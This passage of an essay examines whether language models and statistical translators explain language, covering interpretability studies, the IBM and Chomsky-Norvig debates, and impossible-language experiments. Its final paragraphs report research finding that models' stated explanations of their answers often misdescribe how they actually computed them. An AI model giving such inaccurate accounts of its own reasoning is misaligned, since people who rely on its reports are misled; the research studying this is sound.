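Patching gives better evidence that the representation is shared. Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could change the output language and the concept independently. They also averaged a concept's activations over several languages and put the average into a model that was translating a different word. The model named the concept in the target language, and did so better than when the activations came from only one language. If each language represented the concept in an unrelated way, the average should have been useless.

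*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers found activation patterns for smallness and for oppositeness that appeared in all three languages, along with others specific to each language. When they replaced the pattern for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a word similar in meaning to "small" in the language of the question.

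Brinton and colleagues call the broader idea the interlingua hypothesis. An interlingua is a representation of meaning that isn't specific to any language. If a model converts every source language into an interlingua and generates every target language from it, it doesn't have to learn anything specific to a pair such as Turkish and Hebrew. Its translation quality should then depend only on how well it handles each language separately.

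They tested this by predicting BLEU scores from the models' results on the general knowledge test in the source and target languages. These results accounted for 73.9% of the variation in Llama's BLEU scores and 51.0% in Aya's. Adding the product of the two results, to represent the combination of languages, raised Llama's figure to 74.1% and left Aya's unchanged. These are correlations, and the product might miss a special connection between two languages.

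Another of their experiments comes close to the one that Balashov proposed. They trained two models further on Xhosa, a South African language that the models handled poorly. One version saw Xhosa sentences paired with English ones. The other saw only unpaired text, four fifths of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. These are the BLEU scores for translation from Xhosa into English:

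| Further training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Tiny Aya, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 23.5 |
| Unpaired text | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 24.9 | 27.8 |

Text without translations produced 99% of the improvement in Llama and 73% in Tiny Aya. This supports Balashov's view that models can learn to translate from texts that are not translations of each other. But both models could already translate some Xhosa, and they may have learned the basic correspondences from translations in their original training data. Brinton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they also think models probably combine a shared representation with other ways of translating.

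### Several circuits for one task

All these studies identify parts of a model that affect its output. Other parts might explain the same behaviour equally well, so the studies do not establish how the model does the task.

In a small question-answering experiment, Naufil (2026, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*) turned off 384 heads in 12 layers of Aya 23, one at a time, and had the model answer the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected only the English answers, some only the Hindi ones, and some both. One question asked which substances are more dangerous to be exposed to, and the right answer was "insoluble uranium compounds". Turning off any one of eight heads changed the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". It would be odd to conclude that all eight heads are dedicated to the prefix "in-". The experiment shows that the right answer depended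 on each of them, but not what any of them did.

Researchers often go further and look for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that can do the task without the rest of the model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that each task has one such circuit. In most of their experiments, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had to complete sentences like "After Anna and Paul had lunch, Paul gave the bill to". The model succeeded if it gave "Anna" a higher probability than "Paul".

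A program searched for a small circuit that could do the task with the names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and both were right every time. They shared only 96 connections. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks, covering grammar and computer code, overlapped almost as little. After 20 searches on the task with the names, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 in all of them.

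Several different circuits can each be enough to produce the same output, partly because a model's output is a sum of many contributions. If four components add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the score of the right name and a total of 4 is enough, then 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 both work, although they share no components. A model with tens of thousands of connections has an enormous number of such combinations. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions several circuits with little overlap must exist.

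Their results also contain evidence for a common core. The connections shared by the circuits were few, but 11 of them were enough to get over 90% of the sentences right without the rest of the model. Just three got 86.7%. When the researchers removed these three from the complete model, they found the following:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
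| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Someone who removed one connection at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Deleting only one of two signs of the nurses' sex can lead to the same mistake. So can patching studies that score heads one by one, where a head can score close to zero because another head does the same work.

The program could not find a good circuit for the whole task without the three connections. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names and searched separately for each group. The researchers conclude that no component is indispensable. It is equally reasonable to conclude that the three connections let a single circuit handle both kinds of sentence. In either case, what counts as the mechanism depends on how researchers define the task.

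Even if a circuit works on its own, the complete model may not rely on it. The researchers tested circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, which never happens in normal use. The methods used to find circuits are also sensitive to irrelevant details. One widely used method found different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences.

Chen and colleagues did not study translation, so their results do not show how many separate sets of heads could produce a French sentence. The translation heads have somewhat better support than a circuit found by a single search, because they recur across translation directions and removing them does far more harm than removing other heads. But studies disagree somewhat about which heads matter most. Lasnier and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model in which an earlier study had ranked heads for translating single words from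 English into Chinese. Four of the earlier study's top five turned out to be language heads, but its top-ranked head had a Δ close to zero, and changing the prompts had changed which head seemed most important.

### Why one word and not another

A patching experiment explains a difference between two runs. The studies described here compared French with other languages, a matching sentence with an unrelated one, and a noun with an adjective. None compared two possible translations of the same word, so they can't explain why a model produces "make" rather than "take" for *prendre la décision*.

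Researchers could run a model on *prendre la décision* and on *prendre le train* ("take the train"), swap activations between the two runs, and measure how the gap between the probabilities of "make" and "take" changes. That would locate the components through which *décision* affects the verb. Researchers would still have to find out what those components do, because some component would score highly whether the model relied on which English words usually go together, as the first IBM system did, on the French noun, as the improved one did, or on something else.

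In a translator with an encoder, another patch could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could move only the vector for *prendre* from the sentence about the decision into the one about the train. If the model wrote "make the train", the encoder would already have distinguished this *prendre* from the one used with trains. If it still wrote "take", the choice would depend more on the upcoming English noun or on the vector for *décision*. Variations such as *prendre ma propre décision* would show how widely the procedure applies.

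Explaining the Czech word for the nurses would require a similar experiment, comparing "men's world record" with "women's world record" and tracing where in the model the difference stops affecting the choice of that word. Only staff at Google and OpenAI could run it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody else can patch those models' activations.

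## Whether a model that predicts language explains it

Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts well what people write, or how translators render it, explains anything about the language. They argued about this when IBM's word-based system was new, and they now argue about it with language models as the example. The dispute is older than probing and patching, which are ways to explain the model rather than the language.

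### The disputation of 1992

IBM first presented its method in 1988, and by 1992 the method had divided the field so sharply that a conference in Montreal was subtitled "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods in MT". The empiricists learned from translated text, and the rationalists wrote rules based on linguistic theory. Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* draws on an audio recording of the closing event, a mock medieval disputation in which the speakers had to defend the approach they did not practise.

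Graeme Hirst asked Ron Kaplan, who was speaking for empiricism, how anyone could tell whether a system had succeeded if they couldn't understand it. Kaplan answered that researchers would compare its behaviour with that of people. He thought it was crazy to demand that they understand everything inside it. Such a comparison is a good way to tell whether a system works, but it doesn't explain why the system works.

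Robert Mercer of IBM asked in a keynote talk whether rationalist translation was a cargo cult or "just plain snake oil". Yorick Wilks, who had spent his career on systems that represent meaning explicitly, gave the other keynote. Its published version, *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994), compares IBM to the traveller who claims to make soup from a stone and keeps borrowing ingredients. IBM's system had translated about 40% of sentences acceptably with statistics alone, and the group then added tables of word endings and other linguistic information.

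Wilks wrote that IBM's method "seeks to explain nothing". He gave the example of a metaphor, which "either translates or it does not and you cannot ask why". He thought that if the IBM group could not explain why it got 40% or 50% of sentences right instead of all of them, it was working like a witch doctor who notices that his methods sometimes succeed.

Wilks's criticism was partly unfair. The IBM group could answer question 1, about the computation, as it did for "make the decision", and it could tell whether an error came from the models or the search. But Wilks was right that the system could not help answer question 3, about why people use the expressions they do.

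He declined to use the lack of explanation as an argument against IBM, because he associated that argument with Chomsky and had never believed it. He accepted that IBM's output would be less useful to a translator who wanted to see the reasons for a choice, but called the importance of this "a moot point". Translation is a technology, he wrote, and in the end people must judge it by whether it is worth its cost. He also thought IBM had done the field a great service by pushing statistical methods so far.

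Wilks mainly argued that such methods would soon reach a limit. One of his examples was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". In a language where the word for "several" has a gender, the translator has to infer from what shooting does that the women probably fell. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method getting this right. He admitted that any such pattern would show up in the statistics with enough text, but he thought it impractical to look at more than three words at a time.

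That limit no longer applies. Current models take in whole documents, and the best often rank above human translators. His remark that "you cannot ask why" applies even more to these models, because an engineer could at least look up an entry in IBM's tables.

### Chomsky's bees and Norvig's reply

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the growing use of probabilities in the study of language and the mind. In *Keynote Panel*, a transcript published by the linguistics blog Language Log, Chomsky says that much of this work succeeds only in the odd sense of "approximating unanalyzed data", and that he knows of nothing like it in the history of science.

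He illustrated this with bees. If researchers filmed many swarms and analysed the films statistically, they could predict what bees will do next better than bee scientists can. The bee scientists would not care, because they are not trying to make that kind of prediction. They do complicated experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave a trail of scent.

Chomsky did accept some statistical work. In the 1950s he assumed that a learner could find the words in running speech by looking for places where the next sound becomes hard to predict, because sounds within a word are fairly predictable but almost anything can follow its end. His former student Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if the learner also assumes that each word has one main stress. All the successes Chomsky knew of combined statistics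 with a property of language like this one.

The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who worked at Google, wrote a long reply. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, divides the criticism into five claims:

| Chomsky's view, as Norvig understands it | Norvig's reply |
|---|---|
| Success in engineering is irrelevant to science | It is evidence, though not proof, that something in the model is right |
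| Accurate description is like collecting butterflies, and only principles matter | Science needs both, and most of it has consisted of gathering facts |
| Nobody can understand the models | Nobody can understand billions of parameters one by one, but researchers can study where a model fails and how it improves with more data |
| People do not choose words by consulting a table of probabilities | Word tables are too simple, but there are better probabilistic models, and listeners constantly have to work out what a speaker probably meant |
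| Mathematical proofs show that statistical models cannot learn language | The best-known proof, from 1967, concerns a task unlike the one children face |

Norvig's argument is strongest where Chomsky had made a testable claim. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, though no English speaker had encountered either. He concluded that probabilities give no particular insight into such basic problems of grammar. Fernando Pereira later trained a model with word classes on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical version about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books from 1800 to 1954, too early to contain Chomsky's example, and found the grammatical version about 10,000 times as probable.

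Norvig is less convincing on explanation, as some of his own examples show. One is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English, always writing *ie* would be right 79.3% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75.3%, because words like "science" and "ancient" make *cie* almost three times as common as *cei*. A table of all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate than either rule. But he admits that the table would give no concise insight into spelling, which would require knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages words came from.

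Another example is a Supreme Court on which every justice shakes hands with every other. A court of *n* justices has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes, because each justice shakes *n* − 1 hands and adding these up counts every handshake twice. A table can list the same totals for zero to nine justices: 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36. Norvig regards the formula and the table as the same theory, since they agree in every case that can arise, though the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice. It gives 45 for ten justices, a case the table doesn't cover. Someone who knows why the formula works can also work out that the total falls by one if two justices refuse to shake hands with each other, which nobody could tell from the list of totals alone.

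Norvig compares Chomsky with the television presenter Bill O'Reilly, who said that nobody can explain the tides. Norvig replies that the equations of gravitation explain them, and that why gravity exists at all is a question for religion or philosophy. However, Chomsky's criticism does not require an explanation that deep. A harbour master can predict the next high tide from a record of past ones, but the equations also explain why the harbour has tides. Both the record and the equations belong to science, and a critic can fairly ask which of them a statistical model of language resembles.

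The linguist Mark Liberman, who had taken Chomsky's courses, discusses bee research in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. He notes that Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bee communication, distrusted elaborate experiments. A distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory work that bees were colour-blind, but von Frisch doubted it because he had seen how bees respond to bright flowers. Von Frisch's student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent each day of its 25-day life. Liberman thinks bee science suffered from too few observations rather than too many.

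This counts against Chomsky's account of how scientists work, but predicting how bees swarm is still different from understanding their dance. Liberman agrees that the key aim of science is explanation. Von Frisch and Lindauer collected their observations to find out how bees tell each other where food is.

### Nielsen's circumstantial explanations

In *The Rise of Computer-Aided Explanation* (2015), the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen tries to take both sides seriously. He says that statistical translation provides "circumstantial explanations". In the simplest case, the system translates *bonjour* as "hello" because translators have nearly always done so. He compares this with the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced the proof in 1976 with a computer, and it was too long for anyone to check by hand. Some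 mathematicians felt that it did not explain why the theorem is true.

Nielsen thought it more useful to ask which qualities of ordinary explanations statistical models lack, and how to supply them. A grammar book's explanation is short, uses concepts that apply to many sentences, and covers expressions that nobody has used before. An entry for *bonjour* is also short, but it covers only one word. Nielsen hoped that researchers could use statistical models to discover that verbs and nouns exist, and perhaps to find units of language that linguists had never noticed. As far as he knew in 2015, nobody had done either in linguistics.

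The hope about verbs and nouns has partly come true. Probes can identify parts of speech from a translation model's activations, but the categories come from labels that people chose beforehand. Word classes that a program finds by itself, such as the 50 in IBM's Model 4, come closer to what Nielsen wanted, but someone who already has the concept of a verb must still notice that a class contains verbs.

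Linguists do not yet seem to have learned of a new part of speech or grammatical rule from a model. The closest thing to such a discovery concerns a general property of languages and came out of a dispute about whether models can learn languages that people cannot.

### Language models as theories

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi made a much stronger claim than Nielsen's in his 2023 paper *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his position as saying that the models can serve as comprehensive theories of language. On this view, the model itself is the theory, and a grammar book may be only a rough approximation to it.

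Kodner, Payne and Heinz answered in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that a scientific theory must provide explanations people can interpret, not just predictions. Roni Katzir also replied, calling the models poor theories of human linguistic cognition. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) reports an objection by Katzir and Danny Fox that language models do not separate what is correct from what is likely, or what speakers know from what they produce. For example, people sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are missing", and most of them would correct it on a second reading. A model of text should predict how often this mistake occurs, but a theory of what speakers know should also identify it as a mistake.

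Critics also point to the amount of text models train on. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite estimates that people learn a language from 10 to 100 million words, while large models use trillions. Models trained on only as much text as a person gets are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues think that networks undermine some old arguments about the human mind, but that even the most successful models will have no theoretical value unless researchers can interpret them.

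People in this dispute often combine two claims: that a model can predict language without explaining it, and that it would learn any language equally well, including languages no human could learn. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull connected them in a 2023 newspaper article. They wrote that an intelligence must be able to say what could not be the case, and that ChatGPT cannot, because such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility".

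A theory that fits every conceivable language equally well cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. But showing that a model learns English more easily than scrambled English would not make the model an explanation, because the reasons might be ones that nobody understands. Researchers have directly tested only the claim that models learn every language equally easily.

### Teaching models impossible languages

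The only experiment that Chomsky and his allies had cited was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned agreement between subjects and verbs even from unnatural text such as partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a larger test. They took a collection of English text, changed every sentence according to a rule, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting values. These are some of the rules, applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" and shown in whole words, although most of the actual rules moved tokens:

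| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | *messy his He bookshelf very cleans* |
| Fixed shuffle | The same scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | *very He bookshelf his cleans messy* |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within every group of three | *his He cleans bookshelf very messy* |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence backwards | *bookshelf messy very his cleans He* |
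| Word hop | A marker for singular or plural four words after the verb | *He clean his very messy bookshelf* SINGULAR |

They measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would also have a perplexity of 4.

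English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. Among the local shuffles, smaller groups were easier than larger ones. The reversed languages were much closer to English, and the languages with hopping markers differed only slightly from their English-like version. In a more targeted test, the models predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, but they also learned to predict it when it came four words later.

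Kallini and colleagues then patched activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see how the models chose the marker. In every version, the information about number stayed at the subject's position through roughly the first three layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The model with the English-like rule did this almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than the models that had to count.

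Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hardest cases prove little. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle amounts to a separate random language for each sentence length, so any learner should struggle. They think the informative languages are those that GPT-2 learned almost as well as English, which show that it lacks human limits. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the GPT-2 study never compares impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. In the hopping-marker languages, for example, both rules can be stated by counting, because the marker comes either zero or four words after the verb.

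Later studies extended the test beyond English, with conflicting results. Yang and colleagues trained models on translations of the same texts in 12 languages. At every stage of training, each language was easier for the models than all its scrambled versions, except that Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped was slightly easier than real Italian, by a margin that could be chance. But the models did not separate human languages as a group from impossible ones. Ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English scrambled in groups of three.

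Ziv and colleagues trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on versions of each altered in six ways. The real language was easier to learn on average in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give, and most pairs of learning curves nearly coincided. In seven of the nine languages, the model did no better on the real language than on a fully reversed version. They acknowledge that their setup differed from earlier ones, for instance in how they divided text into tokens and adjusted the learning rate, and that this may have affected the results. But they argue that a measure of human-like learning should not depend on such details. That is a fair criticism, and it applies to their own negative result as much as to the earlier positive ones.

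Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, again found that reversed English was harder for GPT-2 to learn than normal English, with a final loss up to 2.25 times as high. Recurrent networks learned both about equally well, consistent with Mitchell and Bowers (2020). Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that whether reversed English is harder to learn depends on the kind of network.

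For GPT-2, "equal facility" is false in general, because thoroughly scrambling a language makes it harder to learn. It may be nearly true of the languages that matter most to Chomsky's argument, which have simple rules of a kind that human languages seem to avoid. These studies mostly used the smallest GPT-2, a design from 2019, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

It is also uncertain which languages humans can learn. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that it would be deeply unethical to raise children with only an impossible language. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an "impossible" variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain processes the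 two kinds of language in different regions. Both findings can be true, but if they are, success at learning a language is a poor test of whether it is a possible human language.

### Why scrambled languages are harder

Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 learns English more easily because of information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. In "the blue house", "blue" and "house" are next to each other, but shuffling a longer sentence that contains the phrase may put them ten words apart. This would explain why shuffles over larger groups were harder to learn. People probably favour keeping such words close because their memory of earlier words fades as a sentence goes on. A transformer doesn't have this limit, because its attention can reach every earlier word equally easily.

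McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested this with artificial languages of six symbols. They generated several streams of symbols, each with its own three-symbol patterns. They put the streams one after another for a control language and interleaved them for the test language. In a simplified example, the streams A B C and D E F become A B C D E F in the control and A D B E C F in the test. The symbols and patterns are the same, but in the test language a symbol's neighbours give no information about it. With more streams, the useful symbols are further apart.

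GPT-2 learned all the languages almost perfectly, with a final loss within 1% of the lowest possible, but it learned the interleaved ones more slowly and generally took longer the further apart the related symbols were. A different kind of model, trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may learn them more slowly because it predicts one word after another, as people also do when they listen. The languages they tested are far simpler than any human language, and the two models differ in other ways too.

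This is a modest example of a model helping to explain something about language. The experiment suggests a possible cause, predicting words in order, and an effect that researchers can measure by changing the language or the model. The explanation fits in a sentence, but it came from experiments designed to test a hypothesis, and no one could have found it just by looking at a model's predictions.

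Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of the researchers behind the 2024 study, think language models can be useful to linguists in this way. They made the case in a 2025 article and defended it against 25 commentaries in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They reject the argument that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings of words, pointing out that children learn from sounds and nobody concludes that children can represent only sounds. They also think information locality is a real property of languages that linguists had missed or neglected, which is perhaps the closest anyone has come to Nielsen's larger hope.

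One commentator, Philip Resnik, warned that similar behaviour can have different causes. Sharks, for example, find prey by sensing electricity, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists studying dolphins would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine, because they would see which of their assumptions about catching prey were unnecessary. In the same way, if a network learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules, then such rules are not necessary for learning grammar, though children may still use them.

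Futrell and Mahowald disagree with Piantadosi's critics about how much the models can teach linguists, but they do not claim that the models replace linguistic theory. They also oppose the pessimistic view that complex behaviour has no explanation people could understand. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has expressed a similar view, saying that if there were simple rules for recognizing a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers who look inside language models keep needing concepts such as subject, case and agreement, and would have to reinvent them if linguists had not already supplied them. They still recommend the linguistics literature for an account of how people judge sentences they have never heard, or of how much languages can differ.

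## What people know when they explain a language

Most people who speak a language well have never read a grammar of it, and they often don't know why they phrase something as they do. When they give a reason, it may only describe which words tend to go together, which a translation table also records. Critics who say that a language model explains nothing usually compare it with a linguist or a grammar book rather than with an ordinary speaker. Speakers and linguists can answer much more of question 3, about usage, for some expressions than for others.

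### Why people say "big blue box"

English speakers say "big blue box" and find "blue big box" odd. Most can't explain why, except that it sounds wrong, and some don't know they have the preference. *Linguistic research in the empirical paradigm as outlined by Mario Bunge* mentions a reviewer, a famous philosopher of language and a native speaker, who disputed a claim about the usual order of English adjectives even though studies of texts support it. Polish linguists knew about the English order from textbooks, but none thought to look for one in Polish until a colleague showed that Polish has such preferences too.

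Grammar books for learners list adjective order by type, with size before colour. Linguists long did something similar, sorting adjectives into classes and assuming that the order of the classes was simply part of grammar. Scontras, Degen and Goodman (2017) recount this history in *Subjectivity predicts adjective ordering preferences*. They found that a single property, subjectivity, predicts the order well. The less subjective an adjective is, the closer it tends to be to the noun. "Big" is more subjective than "blue" because two people can disagree about whether a box is big without either being mistaken, but they will rarely disagree about whether it is blue.

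This summarizes the pattern better than the list of classes does, but it doesn't explain it. *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences* proposes a reason. The adjective nearest the noun often combines with it first, and the order helps listeners identify the right object. Suppose a room contains three blue boxes, 20, 22 and 50 centimetres wide, and three red ones, 60, 70 and 80 centimetres wide. Someone asks for the big blue box. A listener who first picks out the blue boxes and then looks for a big one among them will take the 50-centimetre box. A listener who first picks out the big boxes from all six might leave that one out, because every red box is bigger, and then find no blue box among the big ones. *Subjectivity-based adjective ordering maximizes communicative success* further supports this account.

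Other explanations concern the effort of processing a sentence. *Incremental semantic restriction and subjectivity–based adjective ordering* lists older proposals based on how easily a word comes to mind or how easy the phrase is to parse. *Predicting cross-linguistic adjective order with information gain* (2020) compares a phrase to a series of questions, each of which narrows down the possibilities. Asking the most informative question first is efficient, and speakers tend to prefer orders that do this, whether their language puts adjectives before the noun, after it or on both sides. These explanations overlap in what they predict, so the preferred orders alone can't show which is right.

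### What speakers know about an idiom

*Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives "The expression 'kick the bucket' is an idiom meaning 'die'" as an example of metalanguage, or language about language. Most English speakers could give that explanation, but they know much more about the idiom. They would not use it in a letter of condolence. They can say "He kicked the bucket last year", but not "The bucket was kicked by my uncle" to mean that he died. They would find "He was kicking the bucket for weeks" strange, although "He was dying for weeks" is normal. Few speakers could state a rule that covers these cases.

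Linguists can explain some of the restrictions on how people use idioms. Geoffrey Nunberg, Ivan Sag and Thomas Wasow pointed out in 1994 that the parts of some idioms have meanings of their own. In "spill the beans", the beans are the secret and spilling them is revealing it, so people can also say "The beans were spilled." Nothing in a death corresponds to the bucket in "kick the bucket", so people can't say "The bucket was kicked" to mean that someone died. A learner can use this generalization to predict how unfamiliar idioms behave.

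Francis Grose listed "kick the bucket" in a dictionary of slang in 1785, but nobody has established where it came from. In one theory, "bucket" was a dialect word for the beam from which butchers hung pigs. In another, a person about to hang himself stood on a bucket and kicked it away. A speaker may sincerely give the second story as the reason for the expression, but would use the expression the same way if they learned that the story was false.

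To translate the idiom, it is nearly enough to know that it means "die". A French translator might write *casser sa pipe*, literally "to break one's pipe", which is equally informal. A phrase table built from enough examples could store the two idioms as a pair, and that entry would contain about as much information as the usual explanation.

### *Pared* or *muro*

Spanish has two common words for "wall". A Spanish speaker chooses between them easily and might explain that *pared* is for indoor walls and *muro* for outdoor ones. *When is Wall a Pared and when a Muro?* (Chaudhary, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds such distinctions in an aligned corpus and turns them into rules for learners.

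From 10 million pairs of English and Spanish sentences, the program collected 157 English words with several common translations that a dictionary's list of senses did not separate. For each word, it trained a simple classifier to predict the translation from nearby words and their senses. The 20 features with the largest weights became the rules for each translation. For example, "stone" near "wall" counts in favour of *muro*.

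These rules are only correlations, like the noun groups the IBM system used for *prendre*, but they still helped people. Seven native English speakers who knew no Spanish and nine who knew no Greek guessed translations and saw the right answer after each guess. They needed about 20 questions to reach an average accuracy of 81% with the rules, and more than 40 without them. The researchers had chosen words that the classifier handled fairly well. Over all 157 Spanish words, the classifier was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for always choosing the most common translation and 70.7% for a neural network that is harder to turn into rules.

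Speakers' explanations are shorter and cover more cases. Native speakers told the researchers that *agricultor* means a farmer who works the land, while *granjero* is less formal and means someone who runs a farm or works or lives on one. A reader of this explanation can choose *granjero* for a man who keeps chickens but grows no crops, even if no sentence in the corpus mentions such a person. Similarly, the rule about indoor walls gives *pared* for a stone wall in a living room, where the word "stone" would mislead the classifier.

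But the speakers' rule about walls is inaccurate too, because the outside wall of a house is commonly called a *pared exterior*. The history of the words explains the difference better. *Pared* comes from the Latin *paries*, the wall of a house, and *muro* from *murus*, typically the wall around a city. The modern words still roughly follow that division. Most Spanish speakers have never heard of this history, so it can't guide their choice, but it explains why Spanish has two words where English has one.

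### Knowledge that speakers cannot state

Schneider and Anastasopoulos note that five-year-olds can form regular plurals without knowing what a noun is. The psychologist Jean Berko tested this in 1958 by showing children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a wug and then a drawing of two. Most said "wugs", a word they could not have heard before. They also pronounced the ending like the *z* sound in "dogs", not the *s* in "cats". Many adults make this distinction all their lives without noticing it.

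Infants pick up some patterns before they can speak. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport reported in 1996, in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, that two minutes of listening can be enough. They made up four words, *pabiku*, *tibudo*, *golatu* and *daropi*, and had a speech synthesizer recite them in random order, in a monotone without pauses. The only clue to where a word ended was how predictable the next syllable was. *Pa* was always followed by *bi*, a probability of 1. Any of the other three words could follow *ku*, which ends a word, so the next syllable was *ti*, *go* or *da*, each with a probability of about 1/3.

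The researchers then played the infants words from the recording and "part-words" such as *tudaro*, the end of *golatu* plus the start of *daropi*. The infants had heard both, but they listened longer to the part-words, for an average of 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for the words. Infants often pay more attention to what is less familiar, so the difference suggests that they had learned which syllables belonged together. The part-words had also occurred less often than the words, which could have explained the result, but the same researchers found a similar difference in 1998 when they made the two equally common.

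The infants had evidently learned something close to a table of conditional probabilities, the kind of quantity the IBM models stored, but they could not have explained it. The experiment used a tiny language in which every word had three syllables, and Charles Yang showed that real English is harder to divide into words this way. The results therefore show that people can learn language from statistics, but not how much of a language they learn that way.

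### Reasons that people and models make up

Speakers who can't observe how they choose their words may still give an answer when asked why. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such answers are often guesses. In one experiment, students memorized pairs of words and later named a detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across several such tests, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from about 10% to 20%. The students rarely mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

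In another study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general ideas about what makes someone like a product. Outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants, which suggests that the participants had no special knowledge of their own minds.

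Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers had found the influences by comparing groups, whereas each participant experienced only one condition and had nothing to compare it with. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are thinking while they do a task, even if they are poor at reconstructing causes later. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right, switching their preference to each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. In that case the shoppers did judge the stockings on quality, as they said, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which they looked.

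The critics' view allows speakers some authority about language. A translator thinking aloud may truthfully report that she considered "take the decision" and rejected it because it sounded wrong. She may not know why it sounded wrong, but even if she invents a reason, her report that she rejected the phrase is still accurate.

Language models also explain their answers when users ask, and researchers can compare these explanations with what happens inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. It had learned to give that explanation from text that people wrote, though it had learned to add differently.

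*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) summarizes several studies in which models' stated reasons systematically omitted what had determined their answers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models to make choices based on certain preferences, then asked them about those preferences in a separate conversation. At one stage of training, a model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions of its preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. The descriptions became more accurate at a later stage. Even an accurate description might not come from the process that makes the choices, so the researchers also intervened in the models to compare what produces the choices with what produces the descriptions.

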